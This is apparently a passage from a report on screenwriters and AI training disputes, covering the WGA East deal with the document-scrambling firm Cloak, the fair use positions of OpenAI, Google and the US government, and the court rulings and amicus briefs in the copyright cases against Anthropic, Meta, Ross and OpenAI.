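In October 2026 WGA East made an agreement with Cloak, whose software aims to scramble documents so that most AI models cannot read them but people still can. This approach needs no cooperation from the studios. Phillips reports in *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company* that the union will offer the software free to members. Non-members who register a script with the union can get it for an extra $10.

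The software is meant for scripts that writers send to agents, producers and potential buyers. Tom Fontana, the president of WGA East, said members would not have to worry about AI companies training on those scripts, or about a recipient reading only an AI-generated summary of an attachment. The second worry has little to do with copyright, but it may matter more to a writer trying to sell a script.

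Cloak can protect only the copies that writers send out themselves. A studio that buys a script needs a clean copy to work from, and can license that copy to an AI developer. Once an episode is released, anyone can extract its subtitles. The protection may also weaken as AI models get better at reading images of pages, because the text has to stay legible to people.

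## The dispute with AI developers over fair use

Most of what the guild wants from the studios depends on whether AI developers need permission to train on copyrighted work. Developers have argued in Washington and in court that they do not.

### What OpenAI and Google asked for

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March, asking the government to protect a "freedom to learn" by preserving "American AI models' ability to learn from copyrighted material".

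OpenAI's legal argument, quoted by TechSpot, was that its models extract patterns and linguistic structures from works and do not exist to reproduce those works for the public. OpenAI said it uses the patterns to make something new without eroding the commercial value of the originals. On this account, a model trained on the third-season comedy episode would learn how sitcom dialogue tends to build towards a joke. Writers have never been able to copyright that technique, and they routinely learn it from each other's episodes. The comparison with human writers is good but limited, because a developer has to copy an episode to train a model on it, while a writer can learn by watching.

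OpenAI also argued that Chinese developers probably had access to the same data already, so restricting American developers would put them at a disadvantage while doing little for creators. This has some force, since an American court cannot easily stop a laboratory in China from downloading subtitles. But it concerns what the law should be, so it would carry more weight with Congress than with a judge applying the four fair use factors.

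Google said in its submission, according to CBS News, that copyright exceptions allow training on "copyrighted, publicly available material" without much effect on rightsholders. The subtitle files are publicly available in the sense that anyone can download them, but the studios did not post them.

Reporters disagreed about whether the companies wanted a new exemption. Engadget's *OpenAI and Google ask for a government exemption* said they did, while MLex's *Google seeks AI investment, adoption from US government* (2025) described Google as arguing for "continued fair use exceptions". OpenAI mostly wanted the government to endorse its reading of existing law, though it listed the United States among countries that "do not clearly protect AI training by statute". Google's request is harder to classify because it mentioned both fair use, which American law already allows, and text and data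 mining exceptions, which exist in European law but not in the US Copyright Act.

In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025), Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, asked the administration to affirm the importance of fair use for AI training and to be ready to act if the courts ruled that training was not fair use.

### Who objected, and what the White House did

More than 400 people in the entertainment industry signed an open letter in reply, *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*. They said the companies were seeking a special exemption they did not need, because they could negotiate licences with copyright holders as other industries do. They added that access to films and music was not a matter of national security.

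Many signatories put "WGA" after their names but signed as individuals, including Damon Lindelof, Ava DuVernay and Craig Mazin, August's podcast co-host. According to MediaPost's *Hollywood Responds To Google, OpenAI Challenges To Copyright Laws*, Natasha Lyonne and Bryn Mooser, co-founders of the film company Asteria, led the effort to circulate the letter. Several employees of Moonvalley, an AI company that works with Asteria and promotes video models trained on licensed footage, also signed it. They had a commercial reason to want their competitors to pay for training data.

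The guild itself does not seem to have filed a response. WGA's list of its AI policy work has no entry for the consultation, and the guild's magazine, Written By, does not mention a response in its account of the guild's AI lobbying. The public docket, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, contains 10,068 responses, so these omissions are not conclusive. But there is no good reason to treat the letter as the guild's own submission.

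The Action Plan, released in July 2025, did not address copyright, but President Trump said in a speech at the launch that an AI programme could not succeed if developers had to pay for every article or book a model learned from. His remarks gave the developers political support but did not change the law.

In October 2025 the Chamber of Progress, a tech-funded advocacy group, asked Trump to have the Justice Department intervene in the copyright suits. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) reported that the group wanted the department to oppose large classes of plaintiffs and heavily multiplied damages. In September 2026 the government intervened on fair use in the New York litigation against OpenAI. According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), the filing appeared to be the government's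 first in any AI training case and carries only advisory weight.

In that brief, the United States (2026) argued that misunderstanding fair use would hold back scientific progress and American prosperity. It asked the court to consider training separately from what a model later produces. Lowenstein's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains that, under the proposed rule, training on copyrighted text would not infringe unless some distinct use substituted for the protected expression. This goes well beyond the Copyright Office's view that some training is fair use and some is not.

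### The first rulings

By then two federal judges in California had ruled for developers in cases about training language models, both in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing works. But he held that fair use did not cover Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to the Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

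Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but his reasoning gave writers more hope. He found the training highly transformative, but thought such training would often be illegal anyway because of market dilution. Meta won because the authors suing it had presented almost no evidence of dilution. Chhabria suggested that famous novelists would probably keep their readers, but that a flood of AI books could stop the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed, a risk much like the one new screenwriters face.

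The guild's first court brief on AI training was in a case about legal research. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, whose editors write short summaries of the legal points in court decisions. Ross Intelligence used those summaries to train a rival search tool, and in February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected its fair use defence. Ross appealed, and on 26 November 2025 WGAW joined WGAE, SAG-AFTRA, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and others in a brief supporting Thomson Reuters.

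The WGA describes that brief as supporting the lower court's decision that training on copyrighted material without consent is not fair use, but the decision was narrower. The judge noted that Ross's tool was not generative AI, because it responded to a user's question by returning existing judicial opinions.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Delaware, also ruled against Ross. The Rio Times reported that the court distinguished the search tool from generative AI, so the ruling does not decide whether OpenAI may train a chatbot on subtitles. The guild can still cite it as an appellate decision that copying to train an AI system can fail the fair use test. The ruling is most useful against a developer whose product competes directly with the material it copied. A model that a studio could use in place of a writer might qualify, but the guild would have to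 persuade another court to extend the reasoning. Neither this ruling nor the two from California binds a judge in New York.

### The guild's two briefs in New York

*In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* combines more than a dozen suits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The plaintiffs include the New York Times, other news publishers, the Authors Guild and novelists such as George R.R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. Microsoft is also a defendant. The WGA is not a party, but it joined two amicus briefs supporting the plaintiffs in late October 2026.

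The first, dated 29 October on the WGA's list, came from SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Musicians and both branches of the WGA. The WGA also names the Directors Guild as a signatory, though press accounts do not. The unions described harm to their members from developers' use of their scripts, programmes and music without consent. *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case* (Phillips, 2026) quotes their complaint that OpenAI was "appropriating the work of middle- and working-class people". *Hollywood backs NYT in AI copyright battle versus OpenAI, Microsoft* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the unions said they were defending more than 250,000 entertainment and media workers.

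The guild filed its second brief on 30 October with the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and others. They asked the court to side with the plaintiffs and argued that the case would have significant implications for other rightsholders.

*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists Midjourney and Runway among those that filed in support of OpenAI and Microsoft. Three studios are suing Midjourney, and Runway agreed to build a custom model for Lionsgate.

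*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) formally supports neither party, but its positions on most of the disputed points are close to OpenAI's.

### Whether training transforms a script

Sag relies on earlier cases about technologies that copy works in order to analyse them. The best known is *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the Second Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Stein, allowed Google to scan millions of books for a search service that showed users only snippets. Sag argues that such copying is fair if it does not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience and does not significantly harm the market. He rejects what he calls vague assertions that a model "absorbs" the expressive value of its training material, and says courts should look at what the model produces under realistic conditions.

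The Hollywood unions argued in 2023 that the Supreme Court's *Warhol* decision weakened the developers' position. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, takes up that argument in its brief in the OpenAI case. The Alliance says that *Warhol* undermines the older decisions on which the defendants rely, that *Authors Guild v. Google* is distinguishable, and that a transformative purpose would not decide the case anyway.

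The two sides disagree about whether a court should consider the purpose of the training step or that of the finished product. In training, the developer copies an episode to calculate weights, a purpose very different from people's reasons for watching it. But a finished model that writes sitcom scripts serves the same purpose as the scripts it was trained on. This difficulty did not arise with a search engine for books, because the search engine did not write books.

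Existing rulings support Sag on this point, since both California judges found the training highly transformative. The unions' case is stronger on market harm, where the judges disagreed.

### Whether market dilution counts as harm

Dilution was one of the most common subjects in the outside briefs. At least 44 of the 56 discussed it, according to a Chamber of Progress count reported in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026). The unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre novelists would worry more about OpenAI "substituting for them on Amazon" as its models improved.

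The remark is useful evidence that someone at OpenAI foresaw the competition, but it is only a prediction, and it concerns novels that readers buy on Amazon, whereas screenwriters sell mainly to studios. While the 2023 contract was in force, Written By reported that the guild had met with every major studio and had seen no evidence that any was using AI to generate written material. That report does not help anyone trying to prove that AI scripts were already displacing human ones.

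Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, told the court that dilution is "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued, for example, that if readers choose AI-assisted romances that copy nothing from *Bridgerton*, its author, Julia Quinn, has no right to keep those books off the market.

Sag objects that copyright gives rights to individuals, which makes it a poor fit for a speculative, collective harm. The subtitle dataset, for example, holds so many episodes that a model trained without the third-season comedy episode would write practically the same scripts as one trained with it. The episode's owner would struggle to show that copying it caused the harm. Sag concedes that "indirect expressive substitution" might count as harm in some circumstances.

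The unions can reasonably answer that, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), courts also consider what would happen to the market if conduct like the defendant's became widespread. Otherwise, a developer could defend itself against each copyright owner by pointing to how many other owners' works it had copied.

Second Circuit law probably favours Sag on this point. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* points Judge Stein to that court's decisions, which focus on whether a new use offers the public a substitute for the original's protected expression. A new sitcom that borrows no protected expression from an old one would not normally be such a substitute.

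*Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Albanese, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also lost some of their evidence in October, when Judge Stein struck out a study suggesting that AI books were displacing human-written ones. OpenAI had argued that the study's author failed to disclose a funding conflict. The author denies there was one, but the plaintiffs did not oppose the motion. Losing the study could matter a great deal, because the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost for lack of evidence on the same point.

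### Whether anyone could license enough material

Developers say that a licensing system for everything they train on would be too cumbersome. Fischer notes that the Justice Department has supported this position for training, though not necessarily for models' responses to users. Sag goes further and calls licensing at internet scale impossible.

That is plausible for the whole web, where a developer would have to trace the owners of billions of pages, most of which are worth almost nothing individually. It is less plausible for Hollywood. A developer that wanted recent American television could license a large share of it from the seven companies that received the guild's 2024 letter. The films in the subtitle dataset would be harder to license because they come from many decades and many owners, but a developer could train a model on some of them without licensing the rest.

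The talent agency WME also said developers should be able to use creative material "but that it should be licensed". Another agency, Creative Artists Agency, joined a brief that described training licences as workable but asked for no particular outcome.

Sag's second argument would apply even if licensing were easy. He says owners have no right to control the market for a transformative use, so fees they might have charged for it are not a loss. Counting them would be circular, since an owner could then defeat any fair use defence by offering to sell a licence. Both California judges refused to count lost training fees, largely for this reason.

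The Second Circuit may be more receptive. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), which both Sag and the Copyright Alliance cite, the court counted lost licence fees against a company whose scientists photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers had already set up a workable way to pay. The Copyright Alliance says robust markets for training licences now exist. Sag replies that some licensing deals only buy access to material or avoid a lawsuit, and so do not establish a broader market.

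If the court accepts that such a market exists, a studio could claim the fees it lost. The guild would then have to bargain for the writers' share.

### Harm to writers who own no copyright

A writer's lost residuals can count under the fourth factor, because they are part of the studio's own loss.

Suppose AI-written comedies become so plentiful that the studio can license the third-season episode to a streaming service for $800,000 instead of $1 million. A court that accepted the market dilution theory could count the $200,000 loss as market harm. That loss includes $2,400 in residuals for the episode's writer.

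If buyers also order fewer human-written comedies and the writer misses out on one assignment, the writer loses at least $32,270 at the current minimum, far more than the lost residuals. But that script was never written, so it has no copyright to infringe, and its absence does not lower the value of the old episode. The fourth factor does not clearly cover this loss, even under Judge Chhabria's theory.

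The unions told the court that unlicensed training also harms "the countless professionals behind the work". Their best argument for considering that harm may be the public interest. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court said judges should consider the public benefits of copying when they assess its effect on the market. In its brief, the government relies on such benefits, including AI's contributions to research. If the court weighs those, the unions can fairly ask it to weigh the damage to creative work too, including the chance that fewer people will make a living writing scripts. The argument does not depend on owning a copyright, but it leaves much to the judge's discretion.

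### Where the New York case stands

On 4 September 2026, the Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs moved for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. According to the Authors Guild (2026), they asked Judge Stein to find that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed copyright by pirating the authors' books and copying them for training. OpenAI asked him to rule that the training was fair use and that its models' outputs do not infringe.

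On 6 November he accepted all 56 amicus briefs, of which 29 supported the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and eight neither. The parties had finished their own briefs by 24 November, when the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026) reported that the court had not yet scheduled a hearing.

Judge Stein has not yet certified the proposed class of book authors, so it is unclear how many writers a ruling for the plaintiffs would cover. He could also decide that some issues need a trial, and the losing side would very likely appeal to the Second Circuit. The plaintiffs' claims concern books and journalism, so even if they win, any claim over scripts or subtitles would need a separate case.
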